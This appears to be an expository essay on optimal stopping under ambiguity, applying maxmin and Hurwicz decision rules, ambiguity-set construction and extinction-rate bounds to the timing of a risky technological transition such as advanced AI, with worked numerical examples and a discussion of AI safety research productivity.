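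The same reasoning applies far beyond the labour market. *A Class of Solvable Multidimensional Stopping Problems* (Alvarez and Christensen, 2019) gives a short proof that more ambiguity always speeds up stopping when the decision maker knows her payoff at the time she stops. Adding models to the set can lower the worst-case value of continuing but can never raise it, and it doesn't change the payoff from stopping, so waiting is worth more than stopping in fewer situations.

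*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) gives a three-period example in which ambiguity about a probability makes an investor act sooner. She can pay 145 for a project whose value starts at 100 and then rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. Money received one period later is worth only a fifth as much to her. If she is sure that a rise has probability 1/2, she waits for two rises. After the first one the project is worth 150, so investing would gain her 5. Waiting is worth 8, because the gain after a second rise would be 80, which she multiplies by 1/2 for its probability and by 1/5 for the delay. If she thinks the probability might instead be 1/4, the worst-case value of waiting is only 4, so she invests after the first rise, one period earlier.

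Christensen considers a closer counterpart to the background hazard, in which someone holds an option to buy a share at a fixed price. The share may crash at an unknown date, and she plans for the worst possible date. Her best strategy is to exercise the option once the share price reaches a threshold, which is lower while a crash is still possible than after one has happened.

*A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2019), also by Alvarez and Christensen, shows that when the payoff depends on two uncertain quantities, ambiguity about them can change the effective discount rate as well as the payoff's expected growth. In the timing model, the background hazard h acts as a discount rate because exp(−hT) shrinks the value of a later crossing, so ambiguity about h is ambiguity about how heavily to discount a delayed success.

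### Why ambiguity can also delay an investment

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) reaches the opposite result for a firm that owns a patent and must decide when to build a factory. The firm can build now and earn profits in two periods, or wait to see whether the second period brings a boom or a slump. The cost of the factory is sunk once the firm builds, and profits in a slump wouldn't cover it.

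In an invented example, the factory costs 100, first-period profits are 30, and second-period profits are 150 in a boom and 50 in a slump. Ignoring interest, if the firm knows that a boom has probability 1/2, building now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 25, so the firm builds. If the probability might be as low as 1/4, building now is worth only 5 in the worst case and waiting is worth 12.5, so the firm waits. Ambiguity lowers the value of building by twice as much as the value of waiting, because a firm that has already built bears the full drop in profits in a slump, while a firm that has waited can decide not to build.

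More risk would also make this firm wait, but for a different reason. If second-period profits were instead 170 or 30, each with a known probability of 1/2, building now would still be worth 30, but the value of waiting would rise to 35. The added risk makes the patent more valuable, whereas the added ambiguity makes it less valuable, even though both lead the firm to postpone building.

Nishimura and Ozaki extend this to a model in which profits grow at an uncertain rate and the firm plans for the lowest rate it considers possible. Suppose the firm discounts at 5 percent, expects 2 percent growth with 20 percent volatility, and then starts to fear that growth could be as low as zero. By their formulas, the value it requires of a factory before building falls from 2.7 to 1.9 times the cost. But the firm also values a given stream of profits less, so the yearly profit it needs before building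 rises from 8.2 to 9.3 percent of the cost, and it waits longer.

Miao and Wang reconcile these results by asking what remains ambiguous after the decision maker stops. Their general model compares two values in every period:

value = max(payoff from stopping, payoff from waiting one period + β × worst-case expected value next period)

If ambiguity affects only the value of waiting, as in job search, it hastens the decision. If the payoff from stopping is also ambiguous, as it is for a factory with uncertain future profits, that payoff falls too, and ambiguity delays the decision if the payoff falls further than the value of waiting. Ambiguity can hasten or delay a failing firm's exit from its industry, because doubts about its future profits encourage it to leave but doubts about what it could earn elsewhere encourage it to stay.

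In their investment model, a sufficiently ambiguity-averse agent may follow the simple net present value rule, which tells her to invest as soon as the project is worth more than it costs. Waiting no longer has any value of its own in the worst case she considers. The same is true for the timing planner who thinks k may be zero.

A transition to a new technological era is more like the factory than the job offer. A worker who accepts a job knows her wage, but a society that decides to make the transition still doesn't know whether it will succeed or how good the result will be. The results that link ambiguity to early action apply to the hazard, which matters only while society waits, so they can't settle the timing question on their own.

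All of these models use sets of priors for which a worst-case plan made today remains the best plan later. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) notes that rectangularity is one condition that ensures this.

### A planned date and a risk threshold

In the central case above, ambiguity about safety progress lengthened the wait from 37 to 65 years, which seems to contradict Alvarez and Christensen. If p0 is known, the payoff from crossing today is also known. Ambiguity about safety progress then affects only what happens if society waits, so it should hasten the transition.

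Their theorem concerns the situations in which a decision maker is willing to stop waiting, and the planner does become willing to stop in more of them. The highest risk she will accept rises from about 5 percent to 14 percent because she expects less from further waiting. But her planned date moves later because she also assumes that the risk will fall slowly. At k = 0.02, the risk takes 65 years to fall even to the higher threshold.

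Ambiguity about the rate of progress can make the planner cross too early if she can measure the transition risk, and too late if she can't. Suppose the true rate is 0.063. If she tracks the risk and crosses when it reaches 14 percent, she crosses after about 21 years, which is 16 years sooner than a planner who knew the true rate. If she can't track it and keeps to her planned date, she waits 65 years, by which time the risk is below 1 percent.

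If the hazard is ambiguous as well, she would accept a risk of catastrophe as high as 33 percent. With good measurements and the same true rate, she would cross after about six years, even though safety research was going well. She would do so only if she still feared that progress was about to slow, and each year of good results makes that fear harder to justify. Precise measurement of the risk seems unlikely anyway. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. A planner with such tests has to decide partly by how much time has passed, and pessimism about progress will then tend to delay her.

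### A rule for the direction of the effect

To predict what worst-case planning will do, ask where the unknown quantity enters the decision.

- Ambiguity about the cost of waiting hastens the transition. The background hazard is the main example.
- Ambiguity about the payoff from crossing usually delays it. This covers both the starting risk and the value of what follows a success. Doubts about that value have no effect if the years before the transition count for nothing, because they then reduce the value of every date in the same proportion.
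- Ambiguity about whether waiting helps can do either. For a planner who must fix a date in advance, it lengthens the wait as long as the slowest progress she considers possible is still well above the hazard, and it shortens or eliminates the wait when progress might be close to zero. For a planner who can measure the risk as it falls, it hastens the transition.

When several quantities are ambiguous and can vary independently, the planner should use all the worst values in the formula at once, because their separate effects don't simply add up. Maxmin can't choose between dates that all have the same worst case. This happens if only success counts and the set includes a model in which every crossing fails, whatever the date.

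## What if the worst case is equally bad at every date?

Suppose a planner can't rule out a model in which a transition today would certainly fail (p0 = 1) and safety research would never help (k = 0). In that model, V(T) is zero at every date, so maxmin gives no reason to prefer waiting 20 years to waiting 20,000, however high V(T) is at some dates in the other models.

The tie disappears if something besides success has value. If each year before the transition is worth s, crossing in the hopeless model only cuts those years short, so maxmin recommends never crossing. If instead the transition is known to have an even chance of success today, but the background hazard has no upper limit, any delay has a worst-case value of zero and maxmin recommends crossing at once. A planner who admits both extremes faces a complete tie again, because in her worst case even the years before the transition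 may never come. Planners with nearly the same evidence could therefore wait forever, cross today or have no preference, depending on which far-fetched models they admit.

### Does maximin make it pointless to reduce existential risk?

An older objection to worst-case reasoning rests on the same problem. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst-case outcome, implies that we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Humanity can never eliminate the risk of extinction. For example, a change in the state of empty space might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and might destroy the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst outcome of every act, so maximin favors whatever brings the most benefit if extinction is imminent.

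He proposes a different rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. If only a successful transition counts as okay, a planner following maxipok chooses the date with the highest V(T), as in the basic model. But she needs probabilities to do that, so maxipok doesn't help if she can't weight the test worlds. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against maxipok on the grounds that many projects rival the reduction of existential risk in expected value, even for people who care mainly about the far future. A planner who agrees might accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a better outcome if the transition succeeds.

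Bostrom's complaint is about the worst possible outcome, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule compares each option's lowest expected value across a set of models. Extinction is possible at every date in all four test worlds, but the lowest chance of success is 0.54 for a 20-year wait and 0.34 for a 100-year wait, so maxmin can still choose between them. The complaint applies to the rule only if the set includes a model in which catastrophe is certain. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* traces worst-case reasoning either to ambiguity aversion or to risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse scenarios. Ambiguity aversion alone doesn't justify treating possible extinction as certain.

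Another reply is that a future full of suffering would be worse than extinction. If a failed transition could lead to such a future, the worst case is no longer equally bad at every date, and a planner who can't rule out that the transition is certain to fail should never make it. But if a background catastrophe could lead to an equally bad future, and she sets no upper limit on the background hazard, the worst cases are equal again.

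### Giving the best case some weight

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed judging an option by its best case as well as its worst. The planner chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and ranks each date by:

A(T) = α × (lowest V(T) in the set) + (1 − α) × (highest V(T) in the set)

At α = 1 this is maxmin, and at α = 0 only the best case matters. The modern version, α-maxmin, applies the formula to expected values over a set of probability distributions. Yu-Jui Huang and Xiang Yu, in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, credit it to Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who derived it from six axioms in 2004. They wanted to separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how she feels about it. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses α-maxmin rather than other models of ambiguity because it requires only the set of distributions, not a prior over them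 or a penalty for each one.

In practice, α is hard to separate from the size of the set. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, the maxmin bettor who thought that 40 to 60 of the unknown urn's balls were black valued a $10 bet on black at $4. Someone who allows any number from 0 to 100 but has an α of 0.6 values it the same, since 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The two also agree about every other bet on that urn, so we can't tell from those choices which of them is more cautious. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) considers a more general form where the worst case comes from one set and the best case from another, which leaves an observer even more to infer from the same choices.

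The best case can still make a large difference. Consider an altruist who can either do a small project worth 1 or work on reducing existential risk, where a good future is worth 100. Suppose first that her work on risk would certainly be enough to prevent a catastrophe but might be unnecessary. Reducing the risk then guarantees 100, while the small project gives 1 if her help was needed and 101 if it wasn't, so maxmin favors reducing the risk. Suppose instead that her work is necessary but might not be enough. Reducing the risk then gives 100 or 0, while the small project gives 1 either way, so maxmin favors the small project. This second case is Bostrom's complaint again, and it is probably closer to real life, because nobody can be sure that one person's effort will be enough.

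If an altruist has no idea of the probabilities, the Hurwicz rule favors reducing the risk when α is above 0.01 in the first case and below 0.99 in the second. Even a very pessimistic altruist would therefore work on existential risk in both cases.

For the four test worlds, though, α hardly affects the date. World 3 is again the worst case at every positive date, and World 2 is the best case.

| α | Best date (years from now) | A(T) at that date |
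|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 23 | 0.97 |

The range is narrow because Worlds 2 and 3 happen to have nearly the same best date. World 1, where the best wait is 118 years, has no influence because it is never the best or the worst case.

If only Worlds 1 and 4 are possible, α matters much more. The maxmin date is then 33 years, which remains the best wait until α falls to about 0.62. At α = 0.5 the best wait is between 18 and 19 years, and it falls to about 12 as α approaches zero. A pure optimist is indifferent between 12 years and 118, because the chance of success at the best date is the same in both worlds. More pessimism shortens the wait slightly in the first example but lengthens it in this one.

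### How a hopeless model cancels the pessimism

Adding the hopeless model to the test worlds makes the lowest V(T) zero at every date, so the Hurwicz formula becomes (1 − α) times the highest V(T). For any α below 1, the factor 1 − α is positive and the same at every date, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The best date is therefore the one an optimist would choose, which is 23 years here. A planner with an α of 0.99 considers herself extremely cautious but behaves as if she were certain of World 2. If her set also includes a model in which the transition is already perfectly safe, the formula's best date is today.

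The effect begins before the bad model becomes hopeless. The next table adds a fifth test world, with a hazard of 0.01, in which a transition today would certainly fail. The table varies the rate of safety progress in that world.

| Safety progress k in the fifth world | Maxmin date | Date at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 55 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 74 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 27 |
| 0 | no preference | 23 |

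As the fifth world gets worse, the planner with an α of 0.9 at first chooses later dates, then much earlier ones. When progress in that world is extremely slow, the chance of success there is close to zero at every date, so her choice has almost no effect on it. She then chooses mainly on the basis of World 2, where the date still matters.

Counting the years before the transition restores some of α's influence. Suppose that progress in the fifth world is zero and that the benefit of success, B, is worth 2,000 years of present life. The best wait is then 33 years at α = 0.5 and 244 years at α = 0.9, and at α = 1 it is best never to make the transition. But if B is 10,000 years, the best wait at α = 0.9 is only 31 years. The larger B is, the closer α has to be to 1 for the best wait to be long.

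### What if the planner can reconsider?

These dates assume that the planner chooses once and keeps to her choice. If she can reconsider, she may prefer a different date. Suppose she uses an α of 0.5 in the four test worlds and plans to cross after 21.9 years. After 20 years, the society has survived a period that would have been much more dangerous in World 3 than in World 2. She no longer discounts World 3 for the risk in those years, so it has more influence on the remaining choice, and she now prefers to cross about six weeks sooner. A Bayesian would avoid this by lowering her weight on World 3 as the years passed without a catastrophe, but α is a fixed attitude.

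The change is tiny here, but it means α-maxmin has no single optimal stopping time that the planner will still endorse later. Huang and Yu note that this can happen even with a rectangular set of priors, for which plans based only on the worst case stay optimal. They therefore look for an equilibrium, a stopping policy that no future self has a reason to abandon, given what later selves will do.

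They work this out for someone who may sell an asset at a fixed price but is unsure of the asset's growth rate and volatility. She sells once the market price falls to a threshold. Suppose the fixed price is 100, the asset's growth rate and the discount rate are both 5 percent, and the volatility lies between 20 and 40 percent. By their formula, the best equilibrium threshold is 38 for a pure optimist, 61 at α = 0.5 and 71 for a pure pessimist. An optimist waits longer because she hopes large swings will bring the market price much lower, while a pessimist takes a smaller gain sooner. Every threshold between the best one and 100 is also an equilibrium, so a pessimist who expects her later selves to sell when the market price reaches 90 has no reason to wait for 71.

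A best equilibrium doesn't always exist. Huang and Yu give an example in which the payoff is the asset's price, which always grows faster than the discount rate. Selling at any fixed threshold is an equilibrium, but a higher threshold is always better. In the example where a best equilibrium exists, more ambiguity-averse people stop sooner. As in job search, stopping gives them a known payoff, so the result applies to a technological transition only when the doubts are about the background hazard.

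### Breaking the tie in other ways

When several dates have the same worst case, a lexicographic rule compares their second-worst cases, then their third-worst, and so on. With the four test worlds and the hopeless model, every date has a worst case of zero. The planner therefore compares each date's lowest chance of success among the test worlds and waits 20 years, the same as it would without the hopeless model.

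This works only for an exact tie. If safety progress in the bad model is 0.0001 instead of zero, the dates no longer tie, and the rule recommends waiting 100 years. The extra 80 years raise the chance of success in the bad model from 0.16 to 0.37 percent, but they lower it in World 4 from 81 to 37 percent. Such a small change in the bad model does not seem to justify such a large change in the recommendation. The rule also needs a list of separate models, because a continuous range of models has no second-worst one.

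Epsilon-contamination starts from a reference model Q that the planner considers reasonable and allows a probability ε that some other model, which could be anything, is right instead. Since that other model could be hopeless, the worst-case value of a date is:

(1 − ε) × V_Q(T) + ε × 0

Here V_Q(T) is the chance of success if Q is right. The tie is gone, but ambiguity has no effect on the choice of date. If Q is the central case, the planner waits 37 years whether ε is 1 percent or 50 percent. An ε of 20 percent lowers her guaranteed chance of success from 0.85 to 0.68, but it lowers the chance by the same proportion at every date. Adding the best case doesn't help, because with unrestricted models the best case is certain success at every date.

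The date does change if the contamination affects only the crossing and the years before it have value. An ε of 20 percent then has the same effect as lowering B by 20 percent. For the central case with a B of 1,000 years, this lengthens the wait from 43 years to 45.

A planner could instead consider every model but penalise each one according to its distance from the reference model. Huang and Yu observe that her plan for when to stop then stays consistent over time, but that she must start with a specific belief. With either method, she therefore faces the question of where that belief comes from. Minimax regret needs no reference model, and a hopeless model doesn't affect the choice of date because every date in it is equally bad.

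### Leaving out implausible models

A planner could also limit the situations in which she uses the worst-case rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner takes this approach to the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures even before science has fully established the danger. Critics call the principle vacuous, extreme and irrational. Gardiner (2004) replies that its core use is defensible under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls:

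- the decision makers lack reliable information about probabilities
- they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk
- some of the possible outcomes are unacceptable

Gardiner thinks climate change arguably satisfies all three conditions. Some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, and the probability of abrupt change is unknown. Not acting would save about 2 percent of world output, the estimated cost of stabilising emissions. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay the doubling of American income per person from 2060 to 2062.

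A risky technological transition fits these conditions less well. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and extinction is clearly unacceptable. But people usually consider such a transition because they care a lot about its possible benefits. Waiting isn't safe either, because the background hazard may also end in extinction. Gardiner's conditions would fit better if the transition offered only a modest improvement and the society faced little danger without it. Maxmin could then support a long delay or a permanent ban, and most people would accept the loss of that improvement.

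Some philosophers doubt that any such rule captures precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that no single formula could replace them. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Martin Peterson's impossibility results for precautionary rules to cases where probabilities are unavailable or values can't be compared. Defenders of precaution had hoped the results wouldn't apply in those cases.

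Defenders of precaution usually also require that a threat be a realistic possibility. This is the most natural remedy for the hopeless model, in which the transition can never succeed, because it removes that model from the set. But the planner has to apply the same standard to background hazards. If she dismisses the hopeless model and keeps an equally far-fetched background hazard, the rule will lead her to make the transition immediately.

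Removing only the completely hopeless model doesn't settle the date. Suppose the planner still considers it possible that a transition today would certainly fail and that the hazard is as high as 0.01. If she considers any rate of safety progress above 0.0001 realistic, she should wait 100 years. Raising the cutoff to 0.02 shortens the wait to 55 years, and raising it to 0.2 shortens it to 15. She therefore needs evidence about how slow safety progress could realistically be.

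## How should the range of hazards and safety progress be chosen?

A maxmin planner's date depends on the worst model in her range, so evidence about typical values hardly affects it. A small change at the edge of the range, however, can move the date by decades. She waits 20 years if the hazard could be as high as 0.01 and safety progress as slow as 0.02, but 118 years if she lowers the highest possible hazard to 0.001 with the same safety progress.

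### Four ways to build the set

The simplest method sets separate ranges for the hazard and the rate of safety progress, and allows every combination. The four test worlds combine the endpoints of two such ranges. The worst case is the highest hazard with the slowest progress, a pair that can be much less plausible than either value alone. If the hazard has a 5 percent chance of being that high, and progress has an independent 5 percent chance of being that slow, the chance of both is 1 in 400.

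A planner can instead ask each expert for a complete model, with both a hazard and a rate of progress, and admit only those models. If ten more people hold the same model, the set stays the same, so a large school of thought has no more influence than a small one. However, a single outlier can determine the date, so the date can depend heavily on whom she asks. She also has to keep each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert believes in World 1 and another in World 4. If she records their hazards and rates of progress separately and then combines the extremes, she creates World 3, which determines her date even though neither expert believes in it.

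If she has data, she can use a likelihood threshold. She finds the parameter values that make the data most probable, then keeps all values that make the data at least a fraction c as probable, where she chooses c. With c at one tenth, she drops any hazard that makes the data less than a tenth as likely as the best-fitting one does. If the data depend on both h and k, this method also captures any link between them.

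The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a single reference model Q and admit every model P within a certain relative entropy of it. For a list of possible observations, the relative entropy is:

R(P, Q) = sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all observations x

This is the average amount by which the data would favor P over Q, on a logarithmic scale, if P were true. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. To choose the maximum distance, Hansen and Sargent imagine a statistician who has a limited amount of data and must guess which of two models produced it. Her average error rate is 50 percent if the models are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. A modeller might admit every model that the statistician would confuse with Q at least 10 percent of the time. (Hansen and Sargent also use relative entropy as a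 penalty, which makes it part of the decision rule.)

Suppose the rate of safety progress, k, is 0.063 in the reference model, and researchers measure the yearly fall in the logarithm of the transition risk with a typical error of 0.05. After ten years of data, the set of plausible rates at a 10 percent error rate runs from about 0.023 to 0.104. At the central hazard of 0.0032, the maxmin wait is then 62 years, compared with 37 under the reference model. If the typical error is 0.2 instead, the set includes zero progress, so the planner must cross today. It would take about 66 years of such measurements to exclude zero, and by then the best date under the reference model would have passed.

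The background hazard is harder to estimate, because the catastrophe ends the record. Suppose the statistician must decide whether a society's hazard is 0.001 or 0.01. Her best rule is to guess 0.01 if the catastrophe happens within about 256 years and 0.001 otherwise. A society with the low hazard has a 23 percent chance of a catastrophe within that time, and one with the high hazard has an 8 percent chance of lasting longer, so on average she is wrong about 15 percent of the time. Watching the society for longer would not reduce this error. With an error cutoff of 10 percent, a planner whose reference hazard is 0.001 could never exclude 0.01 by watching one society.

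A relative-entropy set also limits the planner's doubts to events that her reference model treats as possible. If the reference model gives an event zero probability, every model that gives it positive probability is infinitely far away, so the set excludes all such models.

### When the hazard and safety progress are linked

Whether the two quantities can vary independently affects the maxmin date even when their ranges stay the same.

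| Models admitted | Maxmin date (years from now) | Lowest success probability at that date |
|---|---|---|
| All four test worlds | 20 | 0.54 |
| Worlds 2 and 3 only | 20 | 0.54 |
| Both ranges, with the corners rounded off | 32 | 0.63 |
| Worlds 1 and 4 only | 33 | 0.72 |

As before, the planner waits 33 years if only World 1 (safe but slow) and World 4 (dangerous but fast) are possible. Admitting all four combinations shortens the wait to 20 years because of World 3, which is both dangerous and slow. Intermediate cases between Worlds 1 and 4, with the same ratio of h to k, leave the 33-year date unchanged, because at any date the worst of them is always at one end. (Whether the planner would still endorse 33 years once time has passed is a separate question.)

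On logarithmic axes, the test worlds are the corners of a square, and the third row includes only the worlds within the circle that fits inside it. Each quantity can still take any value in its range, but hazard and safety progress can't both be extreme at once. With this restriction, the worst case at the maxmin date is a hazard of about 0.007 with progress of 0.028. Excluding the corners moves the date almost as far as assuming a strict link between the two quantities.

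A planner who uses separate ranges for hazards and safety progress adds Worlds 2 and 3 to the set, even if she thinks it is cautious not to assume a link between them. Crossing after 20 years rather than 33 lowers her chance of success from 0.72 to 0.65 if World 1 is the real one, and raises it from 0.72 to 0.81 if World 4 is.

If technical change produces dangers and safety methods together, Worlds 1 and 4 are the plausible ones. But a society in constant crisis might neglect safety research, as in World 3. A planner with no evidence either way should probably keep World 3 in the set, though she should know how much it affects the date she chooses.

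### What humanity's survival can rule out

The strongest evidence about any background hazard concerns natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use a likelihood threshold. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so high rates make the species' survival very improbable. Excluding every rate with a relative likelihood below c leaves:

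μ ≤ ln(1/c)/t

The first three rows below give their results as yearly chances of extinction. The last row applies the same formula to the 81 years since the first atomic bombs.

| Survival record | Upper bound, c = 1 in 10 | Upper bound, c = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (early *Homo sapiens* fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (an older, disputed fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 22,800 |
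| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 81 years (since 1945) | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |

This method covers unknown natural dangers as well as known ones, because our ancestors survived both. However, a long record might reflect luck, since only a species that has lasted long enough to study fossils can do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this bias matters. In their simplest model, a species gains the ability to study its own record by chance, at a constant rate. Correcting for the bias then raises the strictest bound by a factor of about 1.2 at most, because a lucky species with a high extinction rate would usually have gained the ability early and would see only a short record. The correction matters much more if the ability always takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years to develop, because the record would then be uninformative.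 They consider such a fixed time implausible, since nearly all biological and cultural change involves some chance.

Even the loosest bound on natural extinction risk, about 0.00007 a year, is small for the timing decision. If natural extinction at that rate were the only background hazard, the best wait would be 36 years with fast safety progress (k = 0.2) and 249 years with slow progress (k = 0.02). The lower hazard in the test worlds is 14 times as high, so nearly all of it must come from other sources. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that they can't offer a similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear or biological war. Their bound also covers only extinction, but a collapse that left survivors could still end the prospect of a transition.

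The long record can't rule out a high hazard today. A yearly hazard of 0.01 since 1945 adds only 0.000004 to the yearly average over 200,000 years, which is well within the bounds. The short record can't rule it out either, because surviving 81 years is 44 percent as likely at a hazard of 0.01 as at a hazard of zero, and no reasonable threshold would exclude that. The hazard may also be rising. *Extinction of the human species* warns that further breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible, and we can learn little about the danger of such a weapon from the years before it exists.

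### What forecasts can add

Forecasts fill some of this gap, though they are judgements too. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, and 6 percent among experts. Spread evenly over the period, these are yearly rates of about 0.00013 and 0.0008. They include extinction caused by AI, which counts as transition risk here, so removing it would lower the hazard. They also leave out collapses that fall short of extinction, and adding those would raise it.

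Estimates of the danger from AI vary more. Gan contrasts the AI Futures Project's 75 percent with the 25 percent that Samotsvety, another forecasting group, gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. He also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5 to 10 percent. A median leaves out the disagreement that an ambiguity set is supposed to represent, so using one as the edge of the range would make the set too small.

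Most of these forecasts also don't estimate p0, the chance of catastrophe if the transition happened today. A forecast for the whole century accounts for safety work done before the transition and for the chance that the transition never happens. Suppose a forecaster expects the transition in ten years and thinks safety work will lower the risk at a rate of 0.1 a year until then. If she gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, her p0 must be 68 percent. The survey figures could therefore understate the starting risk considerably.

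The evidence is weakest for safety progress, because nobody has measured it directly. Bostrom assumes yearly falls in risk ranging from 0.1 percent to 90 percent. Gan fits a rate of 8.3 percent a month to the AI Futures Project's judgements, or a k of about 1 a year. That rate applies to a short period when AI systems do much of the research, so it may not hold over decades of slower progress.

### One illustrative set

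Rounding these figures gives a hazard between 0.0001 and 0.01, safety progress between 0.02 and 1, and a starting risk between 5 and 75 percent. The best date is then anywhere from today to 251 years from now. If the three quantities can vary independently, the maxmin date is 41 years from now, and the planner can guarantee a success probability of only 0.44. The table below shows the effect of changing one end of one range at a time.

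| Change to the set | Maxmin date (years from now) | Lowest success probability at that date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 0.44 |
| Highest hazard is 0.0008 instead of 0.01 | 149 | 0.85 |
| Slowest progress is 0.1 instead of 0.02 | 21 | 0.74 |
| Highest starting risk is 25% instead of 75% | 0 | 0.75 |

The three endpoints that determine the date are the hardest to support. The record since 1945 can't rule out the highest hazard, but the experts' median is far lower. The highest starting risk comes from one group's worked example, and the slowest rate of progress is a convention that isn't based on data. The best-supported figure, the bound on natural extinction, has almost no effect on the date because natural dangers make up less than 1 percent of the highest hazard in the set.

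A wait of 41 years derived from this set is therefore a weak basis for policy. The table is more useful for deciding what to study. Good evidence that k is at least 0.1 would halve the wait and raise the guaranteed chance of success from 0.44 to 0.74.

### How productive would safety research have to be?

A planner can also work backwards. She can choose the success probability she wants to guarantee and compute the slowest safety progress that would achieve it, instead of choosing a range for safety progress and computing a date. In the basic model with a starting risk of one half and a hazard of up to 0.01, guaranteeing a success probability of 0.7 requires k to be at least 0.062, so the transition risk must halve every 11 years or less.

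Gan works through this question in detail for AI. A regulator wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a deadline for reaching each level of capability. The period runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months.

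The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If research is as productive as the fitted value and receives all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. Less productive research takes proportionally longer, so no policy can reach the ceiling within 30 months if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

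Reaching 0.57 isn't enough by itself, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI. Gan therefore constructs a policy in which the company does only safety research for the first 12 months. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development schedule with one eighth of its computers instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety research. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would let the company keep both.

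At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe over the whole period, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the benefit, because the 75 percent was calculated for research at the fitted productivity, and full speed would be even more dangerous if research were less productive. Under the policy, customers receive no AI services until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years.

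All these numbers rest on judgements. The AI Futures Project supposed that strict regulation would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and works out how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of that inferred productivity. They stay the same if the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion.

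The thresholds are more sensitive to whether early research remains useful. If half of what researchers learn no longer applies by the time the strongest model arrives, the policy needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so the regulator can't promise that the policy will work even if the experts' judgement is exactly right.

Gan varies only the productivity of safety research and treats the danger of each model as known, so the only bound of his ambiguity set that matters is the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out. If that is zero, the regulator can't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard, just as a maxmin planner who thinks k may be zero can't count on any benefit from waiting. Limiting the share of computing power that goes to development could even increase the risk. In his scenario, one such limit raises it by about five percentage points if safety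 research achieves nothing, because dangerous models stay in use longer.

### Catastrophes that nobody has listed

So far the planner has assumed that she knows what could go wrong and is unsure only about the probabilities. But with a new technology, there may be disasters that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. They want institutions to move events from the third group into the second by systematically imagining them. Otherwise, they argue, analysts tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

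One proposal for AI follows an American programme for terrorism insurance. In that programme, the government sends insurers a detailed description of an invented attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate the losses. For AI, an agency would write a catastrophe scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would add the result to its total, publish it and write another scenario.

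In the simplest case, the expected yearly loss from a scenario is its frequency λ times its average severity ξ. An analyst who does not speculate systematically still notices the scenario with probability π, so on average she underestimates the loss by (1 − π)λξ. Systematic speculation helps most in the early rounds if analysts would have discovered more of the scenarios on their own over time.

In the timing decision, the background hazard h is the sum of the yearly frequencies of all events that would end the prospect of a transition. If the estimates are right, the total for the listed events is therefore a lower bound on h, and each new scenario raises that bound. But a maxmin planner needs an upper bound, which listing scenarios can't provide. Carpenter and colleagues exclude unimagined events from their estimate by definition, so even a long list leaves the total frequency of those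 events unknown.

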